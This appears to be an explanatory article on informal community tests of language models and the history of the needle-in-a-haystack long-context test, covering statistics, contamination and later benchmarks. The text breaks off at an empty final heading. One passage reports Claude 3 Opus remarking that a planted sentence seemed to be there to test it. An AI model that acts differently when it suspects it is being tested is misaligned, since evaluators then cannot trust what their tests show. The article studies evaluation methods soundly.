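# Informal community tests of language models that became standard probes

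## What a community test is, and the background needed to read one

In February 2026 a short question spread among users of ChatGPT, Claude and other chat products built on large language models, which are programs that generate text one piece at a time. The question was whether someone who wants to wash their car should walk or drive to a car wash 100 metres away. They have to drive, because the car must be at the car wash. In *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, Jo (2026) asked Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 the bare question 20 times and got no correct answers.

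A community test, such as the car wash question, is one that users of language models devise and spread outside any formal benchmark programme. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers and developers use to compare models. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) treats a benchmark as a task and a metric that together represent a phenomenon. In GSM8K, for example, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is a set of grade-school word problems, and the metric is whether the final answer matches the reference answer exactly.

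A community test usually consists of a task and little else. Whoever looks at the screenshot scores the answer, and people argue afterwards about what it shows. IBM's *The viral “car wash” LLM challenge doesn’t mean what you think* described social media as split into two camps over the car wash answers, with one camp taking the answers as confirmation that AI is not so intelligent after all.

Most informal testing never gets that far. *From Feelings to Metrics* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2026) studied "vibe-testing", the users' term for trying a model on their own prompts and judging the answers by their own standards. Of the 51 volunteers surveyed, 82% had done it, and 86% had come across a model that felt significantly different from what its benchmark scores suggested. The volunteers were recruited on social media and 92% used AI daily, so these are enthusiasts. They usually tested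 a model on a task from their own work or compared two models side by side.

Some people try the same favourite prompt on every new model. Ethan Mollick of the Wharton School asks each image model for an otter on a plane, as he describes in *Giving your AI a Job Interview* on One Useful Thing. A private prompt like this becomes a community test when strangers start running it too. Fourrier (2025) shows several of these tests on one slide of a talk about evaluation: how many r's are in "strawberry", whether 9.11 or 9.9 is larger, and a request to draw a unicorn in code.

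### How a model produces an answer

Before a model processes text, software splits it into tokens. A token is often a whole word or a piece of one, and OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* gives a rule of thumb that one token is about four characters, or three quarters of a word, in English. How the text is split depends on spelling, capitals and surrounding text, so "red", "Red" and "red" with a space in front of it can all become different tokens. The model receives the tokens as a sequence of numbers, which don't directly show how a word is spelled. This is one reason to be careful with questions about the letters in "strawberry".

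The context window is the most text, counted in tokens, that a model can take in at once. A 200,000-token window holds about 150,000 English words, by OpenAI's rule of thumb. A model may not make good use of everything in the window, and users invented the needle-in-a-haystack test to check whether it does.

To write an answer, the model calculates a probability for each token that could come next. The software uses these probabilities to draw one token, adds it to the text, and repeats the process. Because of the draw, the same prompt can produce a different answer each time it is run. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours likely tokens. At a temperature of zero, the software always takes the most likely token, but answers can still vary slightly between runs. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing what benchmark scores hide*, reran identical prompts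 while always taking the most likely token, and in 0.2% to 4.9% of cases one run was right and the other wrong. They attribute this to the computing systems that run the models.

A reasoning model is one that its developer has trained to write out intermediate steps before it answers. Users of OpenAI's reasoning models don't see these steps in the answer, but customers pay for the tokens the steps use. Products often let users choose how much reasoning a model does, so two people can test "the same model" at quite different settings. Extra steps don't help on every question. Faghih and colleagues switched on the built-in thinking of Qwen3, a family of Chinese models, for a multiple-choice knowledge benchmark called MMLU. Average accuracy fell by only 3 points, but the models became more dependable across rewordings on 25% of the questions and less dependable on 32%.

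### How little one run shows

Suppose a model answers a certain question correctly 70% of the time. If a test asks the question ten times and requires every answer to be right, the model's chance of passing is 0.7^10, or about 3%. If the test requires at least one right answer in ten, the chance is 1 − 0.3^10, which is above 99.99%.

Comparisons between models are even less reliable. If this model and a weaker one that is right half the time each answer the same question once, the better model does better 35% of the time (0.7 × 0.5) and the weaker one does better 15% of the time (0.3 × 0.5). They tie the other 50% of the time.

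More runs narrow the range of plausible success rates, but slowly. At 95% confidence, seven correct answers out of ten are compatible with a true rate from about 40% to 89%, and 70 out of 100 with a rate from about 60% to 78%. Fewer runs are enough when the results are lopsided. A model that is right 14% of the time has only about a 5% chance of failing 20 times in a row, so Jo's zero out of 20 is fairly strong evidence that the model rarely answers that wording correctly.

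Social media then filters the runs. If 10,000 people ask a model a question that it answers correctly 99% of the time, about 100 of them will see a wrong answer, and those are the screenshots people post. A viral failure therefore shows that the model can fail in that way, but gives almost no information about how often it does.

Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025), in *Prompting Science Report 1*, measured how much the pass rule affects a model's score. They asked GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, 198 PhD-level science questions 100 times each. The share of questions it passed was about 18 percentage points lower when all 100 answers had to be right than when a majority was enough. The size of that gap won't carry over to current models, because GPT-4o is old and the questions were hard, but the stricter rule can never produce a higher score from the same answers.

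They also varied the wording, opening some prompts with "Please answer" and others with "I order you to answer". Averaged over all the questions, this made no detectable difference to GPT-4o. On individual questions the difference could be large. In the most extreme cases, GPT-4o did 61 points better with one opening on one question, and 63 points better with the other opening on another. This is a problem for community tests because most of them consist of a single question, so the effects of wording can't average out.

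Faghih and colleagues found the same weakness using paraphrases that kept each question's meaning. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark they tried, rewording a question changed whether the answer was right more often than repeating it did. One small Qwen model, tested on questions about common misconceptions, gave conflicting results in 6.6% of repeated runs and in 17.2% of comparisons between wordings. On 11% of MMLU questions, a typical model's result on the official wording was the opposite of its result on most of the paraphrases. A user who runs the viral wording a hundred times therefore learns more about how the model handles that wording than about the ability behind it.

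### Which model answered

A chat product can use several models, so its name doesn't show which one produced an answer. OpenAI's *GPT-5 system card* describes a router that sent most questions to a fast model and harder ones to a reasoning model. Once a user reached a usage limit, smaller "mini" versions answered instead. A short trick question looks easy, so a router that sorts questions by apparent complexity may well send it to the fast model.

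OpenAI has changed these arrangements more than once. In December 2025 it stopped automatically moving free users' harder questions to the reasoning model and gave them its fast model by default, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs*. When GPT-6 reached ChatGPT in October 2026, paying users got GPT-6 Sol and free users got a cheaper model. That model was GPT-6 Luna according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *一觉醒来，面向12亿用户GPT-6直接免费，OpenAI成“豆包”了* (2026), but the older GPT-5.6 Luna according to OpenAI's own help page, *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*. For paying users, according to OpenAI, the menu lists Sol only as "GPT-6", the Pro setting runs on a different model, GPT-6 Astra, and ChatGPT may switch to another model after a user hits a limit.

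A screenshot captioned "GPT-6 fails this" could therefore come from any of at least three models, at any of several thinking levels. Researchers mostly avoid this problem by using the developers' programming interfaces, which let them request an exact version. Meincke and colleagues, for instance, report which dated release of GPT-4o they used.

### What a right or wrong answer means

Knowing the exact model and running a test hundreds of times do not establish its construct validity, which is how far it measures the ability it is taken to measure. In an invented example, a user posts a puzzle about a lighthouse with five floors and three windows on each floor, one of which the keeper has bricked up, and asks how many windows it has. The user expects 14. A popular model answers 15, and others share the post as evidence that models cannot reason. But a bricked-up window is arguably still a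 window, and plenty of people would also answer 15, so the test may be measuring whether the model agrees with the poster about what counts as a window.

Formal benchmarks have this problem too. Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 benchmarks from papers at leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. Just over half of the papers (53.4%) offered any evidence that the benchmark measured what it was meant to measure. Most defined the phenomenon they were testing, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing results. Viral tests are therefore not the only ones with flaws, but a benchmark does have a written task and scoring rule, which a critic can examine in detail and repeat.

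Contamination is the presence of a test, its answers or discussion of it in a model's training data. Suppose the lighthouse post gets a million views, hundreds of replies explain that the answer is 14, and a developer later trains a new model on web text that includes them. If the new model answers 14, it may be better at such problems, or it may have memorized the answer to this one. Changing the numbers can distinguish the two. If the puzzle is changed to have four windows on each floor, the answer should be 19, and a model that still answers 14 is repeating the memorized answer.

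Bean and colleagues consider contamination likely even when developers act in good faith. They advise benchmark makers to keep some questions unpublished so that there is always a clean set to test on. A community test has no such reserve because people spread it by publishing all of it.

Training to the test means deliberately training a model on a known test to raise its score. Suppose the lighthouse post embarrasses the developer, who pays writers for 2,000 puzzles about buildings with bricked-up windows and adds them to the training data. The next model gets both the 14 and 19 versions right, so changing the numbers no longer makes it fail. It may still fail a puzzle about the seats in a train with one locked carriage. To an outsider, contamination, training to the test and real improvement all first appear as a model passing a test it used to fail. Telling them apart requires variants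 that differ more and more from the original, or an admission from the developer.

### From social media into formal practice

Community tests have entered formal practice by three routes. One is the model report, the document a developer publishes alongside a new model. The developer runs the test and includes the result, as happened early on with the needle-in-a-haystack test. This makes the test very prominent, but the developer chooses the version, the settings and whether to publish the result at all.

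Another route is controlled study, in which researchers take the viral question, fix the model version, repeat the runs and vary one thing at a time. Jo did this with the car wash question by adding different instructions to the prompt. *The Model Says Walk* (2026) tested seven models on six phrasings of the same problem. It also varied the distance to the car wash and used a trip to a coffee shop as the control.

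Last, a community test can be absorbed into a benchmark. For *Humanity's First Exam*, a benchmark from Google, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) collected widely shared posts of elementary mistakes, sorted the mistakes by the skill involved, and then wrote new prompts. The finished set has 544 prompts. They test the same kinds of mistake as the viral posts, and a failure must still look absurd to an ordinary person.

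Three questions apply to any community test. The first is what it measures, once someone has defined a pass precisely and counted passes over enough runs and wordings. The second is what else could explain the result: an ambiguous question, the way text is split into tokens, a weaker model served under a familiar name, or chance. The third is how fame changes the test. Once a test is well known, its question and answer appear in the text that developers use to train later models, so a pass is weaker evidence than it was when the test was new.

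## Late 2023 and early 2024: finding one sentence in a long text

In November 2023 OpenAI announced GPT-4 Turbo, a model with a context window of 128,000 tokens. That is about 300 book pages, and 16 times the previous limit of the GPT-4 model in ChatGPT, according to the AI news site The Decoder. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, stressed the model's accuracy on long texts when he presented it. Within days, the developer Greg Kamradt checked that claim by hiding one sentence in a long text and asking the model about it. Kamradt called this a needle in a haystack, and by March 2024 Google and Anthropic were publishing their own scores on the test.

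Researchers had built similar tests earlier in 2023. Mohtashami and Jaggi introduced passkey retrieval, in which a model has to repeat a passkey hidden in a long stretch of repetitive filler. They tried it on LLaMA-7B, a small model from Meta, with texts of up to 32,000 tokens. In July, Nelson Liu and colleagues at Stanford, Berkeley and Samaya AI published "Lost in the Middle". They found that models use information well when it is at the beginning or end of a long input but tend to miss what is in the middle, and that longer inputs make this worse. The Decoder names their paper as Kamradt's inspiration, which would explain why Kamradt varied the position of the hidden sentence as well as the length of the text.

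### How the test works

Kamradt's haystack consisted of essays by the investor Paul Graham on subjects such as startups and programming languages. The needle was an unrelated sentence stating that "the best thing to do in San Francisco" is to "eat a sandwich and sit in Dolores Park on a sunny day".

The procedure in *Needle In A Haystack* (Kamradt, 2023) is to hide the sentence, ask the model for it, and repeat at other lengths and depths. Depth is how far into the text the needle sits, from 0% at the start to 100% at the end. For a single test, the software might cut the essays to 64,000 tokens and insert the needle at 50% depth, with about 24,000 words of Graham's essays on each side. The software then asks the model, "What is the most fun thing to do in San Francisco?", and GPT-4 scores the answer against the needle.

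Kamradt tested GPT-4 Turbo at 15 text lengths, from 1,000 to 128,000 tokens, and 15 depths, for a total of 225 combinations. The slides *LLM Context Length Testing* show the results as a grid, with length along one side and depth along the other. The cells range in colour from green for full marks to red for none.

### Kamradt's results

GPT-4 Turbo's recall was good up to about 73,000 tokens. In longer texts, its recall fell when the needle was between 7% and 50% of the way through, according to The Decoder, or between 10% and 50%, according to the slides. It found a needle at the very beginning of the text at every length.

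Each cell is based on only one or two answers, because Kamradt ran most combinations once and only those with longer texts twice. If a model finds the needle 80% of the time at some length and depth, two runs will both succeed 64% of the time, and the cell will then look as green as one where the model never fails. On the GPT-4 Turbo chart, most of the cells without a perfect score show 55% or 65%, which probably means one good answer and one bad one.

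The Decoder warned that the results were not yet statistically significant. That's fair for any single cell, but probably too harsh for the weak region as a whole. That region, above 73,000 tokens and between 7% and 50% depth, covers about 40 cells, or roughly 80 answers, and random failures would not have clustered there.

Anthropic released Claude 2.1 on 21 November. *Introducing Claude 2.1* (2023) advertised an "industry-leading" context window of 200,000 tokens, enough for more than 500 pages, and suggested uploading the *Iliad*. In the *Claude 2.1 Model Card Appendix*, the company admitted that its earlier long-context models could miss information in the middle of a text, and said the new model had improved on this.

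Kamradt tested the model the same day on a finer grid of 35 lengths and 35 depths, or 1,225 cells. The depths are closer together near the start and end of the text. Near the start they include 0.89%, 1.19% and 1.60%, while around the middle they are about seven percentage points apart. There is no mention of repeated runs in the slides.

The Decoder reported that Claude 2.1 found nearly every needle at the very beginning and end of the text. Elsewhere, its recall began to decline at about 24,000 tokens and dropped sharply above about 90,000. The Decoder concluded that the long window was basically useless wherever reliability mattered, and advised people to give models 8,000 to 16,000 tokens at a time.

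A user of OpenAI's developer forum could not reproduce GPT-4 Turbo's weak region. In *Validating Middle of Context in GPT-4-128K*, the user adapted Kamradt's code to retest the model in and around that region, with the same essays, needle and question. The rerun covered 49 combinations of text length (60,000 to 120,000 tokens) and needle depth (20% to 80%), 20 of which fell inside Kamradt's weak region. GPT-4 Turbo found the needle all 49 times. A model that missed it 6% of the time would have about a 5% chance of doing that. The user also asked the question with no needle in the text, and the model replied that it could not find the information.

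The forum user suspected LangChain, a software library that Kamradt's code had used to pass the text to the model, but never ran the test through the library to see whether the failures came back. Still, the two results differ too much for chance to be a likely explanation, so some detail of the set-up probably mattered a great deal.

### Why it spread

The test was cheap to run. One pass over the GPT-4 Turbo grid used about 14 million tokens, which cost roughly $145 at OpenAI's launch price of one cent per thousand. Nobody had to write questions or grade answers by hand. Kamradt also published the code under a licence that lets anyone reuse it, and people could use their own needle, filler or model by changing a few settings.

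The chart also helped, because someone who knows nothing about language models can see a red patch and understand that the model fails to find the sentence there. The test also concerned the size of the context window, which developers were advertising.

Variants appeared almost immediately. LlamaIndex, a company whose software connects language models to documents, has a notebook called *Stress-Testing Long Context LLMs with a Recall Task*. It credits Kamradt's post and contains a log from 9 November, the day after his run. The needle is "Jerry's favorite snack is Hot Cheetos", and the haystack is Uber's annual report for 2021. The report was about 290,000 tokens long, too long for either model tested, so the software fed it to them in parts and combined the answers.

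With one method of combining the answers, GPT-4 Turbo named the snack at 8 of 11 positions, and Claude 2, the predecessor of Claude 2.1, named it at 1. With another method, GPT-4 Turbo named it at 2 of 11. Each position got a single run, but the needle and document were the same throughout, so anyone who saw only one of GPT-4 Turbo's two results would have misjudged the model.

In December Aparna Dhinakaran announced a version that used random seven-digit numbers as needles. Whiting (2023), writing on a personal blog, called it a powerful analysis and GPT-4 the clear winner. A random number is similar to the old passkey, and a model cannot guess it or answer with an opinion instead. The San Francisco sentence lacks this advantage, which soon caused problems.

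### Claude 2.1: could not find it, or would not say?

Anthropic answered Kamradt in early December. It had rerun the test, and Claude 2.1 scored 27%. When Anthropic added one sentence, "Here is the most relevant sentence in the context:", the score rose to 98%. Willison (2023) recorded both figures in *6th December 2023*.

Anthropic placed the sentence at the start of Claude's answer, not in the question. Developers can do this because a model writes by continuing whatever text it has so far. After that opening, the most likely continuation is a quotation from the document. Without the opening, Claude 2.1 often wrote that the essay gave no definitive answer about the most fun thing to do in San Francisco.

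Anthropic attributed this to training. AI Sidequest's *Claude fights back against "one weird trick"* quotes the company as saying that it had trained Claude 2.1 on data meant to reduce inaccuracies, including by teaching the model not to answer from a document that doesn't justify an answer. The company believed this made the model less likely to rely on an out-of-place sentence. In its launch announcement, Anthropic had promoted the same tendency as a strength, saying that Claude 2.1 was much more likely to demur than to give incorrect information.

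The Decoder's *Anthropic's long context "prompt hack" shows the weirdness of LLMs* describes a second example from Anthropic. Researchers inserted a line declaring 21 November "National Needle Hunting Day" into a legal text, and Claude 2.1 did not treat the holiday as real. Anthropic also reported that the model did better when the target sentence fit the document.

The wording of Kamradt's test may have made things worse. flyingpenguin's *Anthropic Claude Rated for Incorrect Answers and False Claims* pointed out that the needle gives the *best* thing to do in San Francisco, while the question asks for the *most fun*. These differ, so it is arguably correct to answer that the text doesn't settle the question, though most people would still want the answer to mention the sandwich.

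The same blog made a weaker objection, accusing Anthropic of moving the goalposts. The added sentence contains nothing about San Francisco and gives no hint of where the needle is, so Claude 2.1 still had to pick out one sentence from as many as 150,000 words. A model that could not find the needle could not have done this 98% of the time. Anthropic was therefore right that most of the red on Kamradt's chart came from Claude 2.1 declining to use a sentence it could find.

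The chart could still have been right, because someone who asked Claude 2.1 a plain question about a stray fact in a long document would have got the performance that scored 27%. Few users knew about the extra sentence, and in a chat they could ask the model to begin its answer with it but could not write that opening themselves.

The fix also has a drawback that the test can't detect. Every haystack in the test contains a needle, so the test doesn't penalize a model for always quoting something. In ordinary use the answer is often missing from the document, and a model that has already written "here is the most relevant sentence" is more likely to quote one anyway. Measuring this would require haystacks with no needle, like the one the forum user tried on GPT-4 Turbo.

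Reluctance cannot be the whole explanation, because Claude 2.1 answered the same odd question in short texts and declined in long ones. Perhaps the model gives a stray sentence less weight when hundreds of pages surround it. If so, failure to find the sentence is hard to separate from reluctance to use it, and both get worse as the text gets longer.

### Changing the needle

GPT-4 Turbo had a different problem with the San Francisco sentence. In *LLM In-Context Recall is Prompt Dependent*, Machlab and Battle (2024) ran the test on nine models with the same three needles. The first was Kamradt's San Francisco sentence. The second had the same structure but used invented places, saying that the best thing to do in "Thornfield Hollow" was to eat a sandwich in the "Harmony Glen Nature Preserve". The third said that a fictional company, PistachioAI, had received a patent before its first major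 funding round.

They kept Graham's essays as filler and told every model to use only the information provided. They also asked for the "best" thing to do, which removed the mismatch between needle and question. They tested eight of the models on a grid of 35 lengths by 35 depths, and GPT-4 Turbo on a 25 by 25 grid to save money. This produced 31,275 answers, one per cell for each needle, which GPT-4 Turbo graded from 1 to 5. A model's recall score is the share of the possible points it earned.

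| Model | Context window (tokens) | PistachioAI | Thornfield Hollow | San Francisco |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo (January 2024) | 128,000 | 100% | 93.7% | 68.2% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (November 2023) | 16,385 | 99.9% | 99.8% | 98.9% |
| Mistral 7B, version 0.2 | 32,768 | 98.3% | 94.8% | 90.5% |
| Llama 2 13B | 4,096 | 99.9% | 94.1% | 97.4% |
| Mistral 7B, version 0.1 | 32,768 | 43.6% | 40.9% | 44.1% |

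GPT-4 Turbo's recall thus ranged from perfect to poor depending on the sentence it had to find and the question about it. The low score, 68.2% of the points, overstates how often it was right, because a completely wrong answer still earned one point out of five. If every answer was either completely right or completely wrong, about 60% were right.

When GPT-4 Turbo failed the San Francisco test, it recommended the Golden Gate Bridge, Fisherman's Wharf and a ferry to Alcatraz, despite the instruction to use only the text. It was answering from its training data, which contains plenty of advice about San Francisco but none about Thornfield Hollow. These failures became more common once the text passed 32,000 tokens, except when the sentence was at the very top or bottom.

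Machlab and Battle conclude that no single needle can measure a model's recall. Their evidence is strong for GPT-4 Turbo, but it is less clear how general the problem was. Llama 2 13B did slightly better on the San Francisco needle than on the one about the invented town. The first version of Mistral 7B did badly on all three needles, so any one of them would have shown its poor recall. GPT-4 Turbo was also the only model they tested beyond about 33,000 tokens, so short context windows may be the only reason the others didn't show the problem.

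This result also conflicts with the forum user's rerun, in which GPT-4 Turbo found the same San Francisco needle 49 times out of 49. The rerun tested a 2023 release of the model and used a different question and instructions. Either the release or the wording could explain the conflict. A red cell in this test can mean that the model failed to find the needle, found it but did not report it, or relied instead on what it had learned about San Francisco in training. Someone has to read the answers to tell which happened.

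### Into the developers' reports

Google adopted the test for Gemini 1.5 Pro, which it introduced in February 2024. Google Cloud reports that the model's recall was above 99.7% for haystacks of up to a million tokens in text, video and audio. It also says that recall in text stayed near-perfect up to 10 million tokens, or about 7.5 million words. Three months earlier, Kamradt's chart had shown GPT-4 Turbo's recall declining at 73,000 tokens.

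Anthropic released the Claude 3 family in March, and the *Claude 3 Model Card* describes its changes to Kamradt's test. Kamradt had used one needle and one set of essays. Anthropic picked at random from 30 pairs of needles and questions, and added a second haystack of Wikipedia, legal, financial and medical texts. It also ran 20 variations of every combination of length and depth, so no cell rested on only one or two answers.

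Claude 3 Opus, the largest of the new models, averaged 99.4% over all lengths and 98.3% at 200,000 tokens. Claude 2.1 averaged 94.5% over all lengths and 92.7% at 200,000 tokens, where it did slightly better than the two smaller Claude 3 models.

However, Anthropic had kept the extra sentence. It gave all the models a version of that sentence, which the model card says improves recall "by reducing refusals". Anthropic's version is therefore a better test of whether a model can find a sentence than Kamradt's was. But it doesn't test the behaviour that people had argued about in December, and a reader who compares Claude 2.1's 94.5% with the earlier 27% could easily mistake the change of prompt for an improvement in the model.

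One answer from Claude 3 Opus became better known than the scores. The needle was a claim that figs, prosciutto and goat cheese were the most delicious pizza topping combination, according to an "International Pizza Connoisseurs Association". Opus quoted the sentence and added that it seemed out of place among documents about programming languages, startups and finding work you love. It wrote that it suspected someone had put the sentence there "as a joke or to test if I was paying attention".

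Alex Albert, a prompt engineer at Anthropic, posted the answer on X and called it "meta-awareness". VentureBeat's *Anthropic's Claude 3 knew when researchers were testing it* was more cautious and suggested that the model might have learned about needle tests from its training data. The model may not have needed that knowledge, because a claim about goat cheese is conspicuous among essays on startups, and a human reader who had never heard of the test might well have made the same remark.

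The remark is more useful as a criticism of the test. The needle's strangeness had apparently led Claude 2.1 to refuse, and it led Opus to comment. Both results depended partly on how the model treated a sentence that obviously didn't belong, which is not what people usually want to know when they give a model a long contract. Albert used the episode to call for more realistic evaluations, and Anthropic warned in the model card that the task was contrived and that this could become a limitation.

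The test continued to appear in model reports for a time. In *Multi Needle in a Haystack*, published by LangChain that March, Gola (2024) called it one of the most popular and cited benchmarks of its kind and introduced a harder version with several needles. In June, Anthropic's *Claude 3.5 Sonnet Model Card Addendum* cited Kamradt and reported 99.7% recall for the new model, both on average and at the full 200,000 tokens, which left later models almost no room to improve. Chroma's *Context Rot* later observed that people often assumed from such scores that models handled every kind of long-text task equally well.

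## 2024 to 2026: what near-perfect needle scores hid

Kamradt's question has 11 words, and eight of them also occur in the needle. Six of those appear in a row, "thing to do in San Francisco", so an ordinary text search for that phrase would find the needle. The needle also stands out because a tip about sandwiches has nothing to do with essays on startups. The whole answer is in one sentence, so a model that has found it only needs to copy it.

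*NoLiMa* (Modarressi, Deilamsalehy and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark built to avoid matching words between needle and question. One needle is "Actually, Yuki lives next to the Kiasma museum", and the question is which character has been to Helsinki. The only word they share is "to". Answering requires knowing that Kiasma is in Helsinki and inferring that someone who lives next door has been to the city. If the needle were "Yuki has been to Helsinki", the test would be about as easy as Kamradt's.

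From 2024 on, researchers removed these aids one after another, and models with near-perfect needle scores began to fail.

### Several needles, and needles that look alike

In March 2024 Gola hid one, three or ten pizza ingredients in a long text and asked GPT-4 Turbo for all of them. Every needle repeated the question's phrase about the secret ingredients of the perfect pizza, so the wording still matched and only the number of facts changed. GPT-4 Turbo missed more ingredients when there were more to find or when the text was longer. In one run, with ten needles in 24,800 tokens, it named only pear slices, espresso-soaked dates, gorgonzola dolce and candied walnuts, the last four in the text. With ten needles, it began to miss those near the start of the text at about 25,000 tokens, compared with about 73,000 in Kamradt's single-needle run.

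When Gola asked for the first letter of each ingredient instead, GPT-4 Turbo did worse again. The results come from one model and three runs per setting, so only the direction of the effect is reliable. The question also didn't say how many ingredients there were, so nothing in it indicated that four was too few.

A month later, Hsieh, Sun and colleagues (2024) at the chipmaker Nvidia published *RULER*, a much larger test with needles that assign "magic numbers" to words. In the plain version, the text contains one such needle, for example for the word "long-context", and the model has to report its number. In harder versions, the text also contains magic numbers for other words, so the needle no longer stands out, and in the most extreme version the whole haystack consists of such sentences. In other tasks, the model has to report several numbers at once.

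Some of the tasks go beyond finding needles. In one, the text states that X1 is 12345, then much later that X2 equals X1, and later that X3 equals X2. The model has to list every variable with the value 12345. In another, it has to name the most frequent words in a very long list. There are 13 tasks, and the team ran 17 models on 500 examples of each task at each length.

Hsieh and colleagues define a model's effective length as the longest input at which its average score over the 13 tasks exceeds 85.6%, the score of the small model Llama 2 7B at 4,000 tokens. The models in the table are all from 2024 or earlier.

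| Model | Advertised window (tokens) | Effective length (tokens) | Score at 4,000 | Score at 32,000 | Score at 128,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1 million | over 128,000 | 96.7% | 95.9% | 94.4% |
| GPT-4 | 128,000 | 64,000 | 96.6% | 93.2% | 81.2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 128,000 | 64,000 | 96.5% | 94.8% | 66.6% |
| Yi 34B | 200,000 | 32,000 | 93.3% | 87.5% | 77.3% |
| Llama 3 70B, extended by Gradient AI | 1 million | 16,000 | 95.1% | 85.4% | 72.1% |
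| LWM 7B | 1 million | below 4,000 | 82.3% | 69.1% | 65.0% |

Gemini 1.5 Pro was the only model that stayed above the bar at every length. The effective lengths are less precise than they look, because the bar is arbitrary. Gradient AI's model has an effective length of 16,000 tokens instead of 32,000 because it missed the bar by 0.2 points at 32,000, a difference well within chance. The scores themselves are more informative. LWM scored lower than Llama 2 7B even at 4,000 tokens, so length was not its main problem.

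Yi 34B was almost perfect on the plain needle test, but its score dropped by about 40 points at 256,000 tokens when competing needles filled the haystack. That length is beyond its advertised window, which may explain part of the drop. The model often found the right area of the text but returned a number from a nearby sentence. In one word-counting task at 128,000 tokens, it copied more than 80% of its output from the worked example in the prompt.

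RULER therefore shows that a needle is easier to find when nothing around it looks similar. It doesn't test whether a model can find the needle without matching words, because the question still contains the exact word paired with the number in the needle. It also doesn't measure reluctance to answer, because Hsieh and colleagues supplied the opening words of the answer to prevent refusals, as Anthropic did with Claude 2.1.

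They also concede that they could not check whether scores on tasks like variable tracking predict performance on real documents, and they recommend more realistic tests where possible. Their example is NoCha, introduced in *One Thousand and One Pairs* (Karpinska et al., 2024), which uses pairs of claims that readers wrote about books they had read. The evidence is already in the story, so nobody has to insert a needle.

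### Facts that a model has to combine

*NeedleBench* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tests finding facts separately from combining them. It uses made-up needles, such as a "Stardust Shard" hidden on "Emerald Island", so that models cannot answer from memory. In one task a model reports a single needle, in another it reports several, and in a third it has to reason from two to five of them. The needles in the third task describe family relationships. For instance, one sentence might name Carl's father and another, 50,000 tokens away, the father's mother, and the model would have to identify Carl's eldest ancestor.

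A later version tested 12 models with downloadable weights at 128,000 tokens. Scores ranged from 93% to 100% for finding a single needle, from 85% to 99% for reporting several, and from 7% to 48% for a reasoning task that required combining them. Llama 3.1 70B got 99.9% on the single needle and 18% on the reasoning task. At 32,000 tokens, even the very small Qwen 2.5 1.5B found the single needle 96% of the time, but it got only 8% on the reasoning task.

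These scores don't show whether models struggle with the length of the text or with the reasoning. The Ancestral Trace Challenge, also part of NeedleBench, helps to separate the two because its text contains only family relationships, all of which matter. The number of facts doubles at each step from 2 to 512, but even 512 facts take up only 9,600 tokens. The table gives the percentage of questions each model answered correctly.

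| Model | 8 facts (600 tokens) | 32 facts (1,000) | 64 facts (1,500) | 128 facts (2,700) | 256 facts (5,000) | 512 facts (9,600) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 87.5 | 97.5 | 90.0 | 70.0 | 65.0 | 15.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 87.5 | 75.0 | 62.5 | 37.5 | 2.5 | 0.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (thinking) | 92.5 | 67.5 | 40.0 | 15.0 | 7.5 | 2.5 |
| o3-mini | 97.5 | 82.5 | 30.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| GPT-4o | 82.5 | 17.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

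GPT-4o has a context window of 128,000 tokens, but it failed every question with 64 facts, about two pages of text. So a model can fail to combine facts even when the text easily fits in its window.

Part of the decline comes from having to get more facts right at once. A model that handles each fact correctly 99% of the time would get all 64 facts right 53% of the time (0.99^64) and all 512 right 0.6% of the time. GPT-4.1 dropped from 62.5% at 64 facts to 37.5% at 128, very close to the 39% (0.625²) that a constant error rate per fact would produce. At 256 facts the same rate would give about 15%, but GPT-4.1 got 2.5%, so something else also lowered its score.

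Li and colleagues read roughly a tenth of the wrong answers to one type of question. The strong models' most common mistake was stopping too early, which the researchers call "under-thinking". The reasoning ended with a claim that nothing more could be inferred, although the next link in the chain was in the text.

The Challenge tests long chains of reasoning and is a poor measure of how well models find things in long documents. It also predates the current reasoning models, which would probably do much better. *Long-context Language Models Fail in Basic Retrieval Tasks Without Sufficient Reasoning Steps* (Yu, Qi and colleagues, 2025) found that models with near-perfect scores on standard retrieval still failed some basic cases, and that having them write out enough steps largely solved the problem.

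### Taking away the matching words

NoLiMa keeps Kamradt's format of one needle in a long text but removes the words that the question and needle share, as in the Kiasma example. Modarressi and colleagues tested 13 models with advertised context windows of at least 128,000 tokens. Most did well on texts under 1,000 tokens, but at 32,000 tokens most scored less than half as high. GPT-4o, one of the best, fell from 99.3% to 69.7%.

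They attribute this to attention, the mechanism by which a model weighs earlier tokens when it produces the next one. If "Helsinki" is in both the question and the needle, the match is strong. Without a shared word, the model has to find a weaker association among tens of thousands of other tokens. In a control experiment, they put matching words back, and the task became much easier at the same lengths. This is good evidence that shared words accounted for a large part of the ordinary needle score.

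Chroma, a company that sells retrieval software, objected that NoLiMa tests outside knowledge as well as matching. By its count, 72.4% of the benchmark's pairs of needle and question require such knowledge, for example where Kiasma is. That is a fair criticism of the absolute scores, but it doesn't explain why scores fall in longer contexts, because the questions require the same knowledge at 1,000 tokens as at 32,000.

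Small models still score poorly on NoLiMa. *Query-Guided RoPE Modulation for Lost-in-the-Middle Mitigation in Long-Context LLMs* (November 2026) reports that Qwen3-4B scored 30.6% at 4,000 tokens and 4.0% at 32,000, while Qwen2.5-7B scored 36.7% and 17.2%. The paper's method, which adjusts how the model encodes the positions of words, raised Qwen2.5-7B's scores to 56.5% and 29.1%. In NeedleBench, the same Qwen2.5-7B had found a plain needle 99.9% of the time at 32,000 tokens.

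### Context Rot

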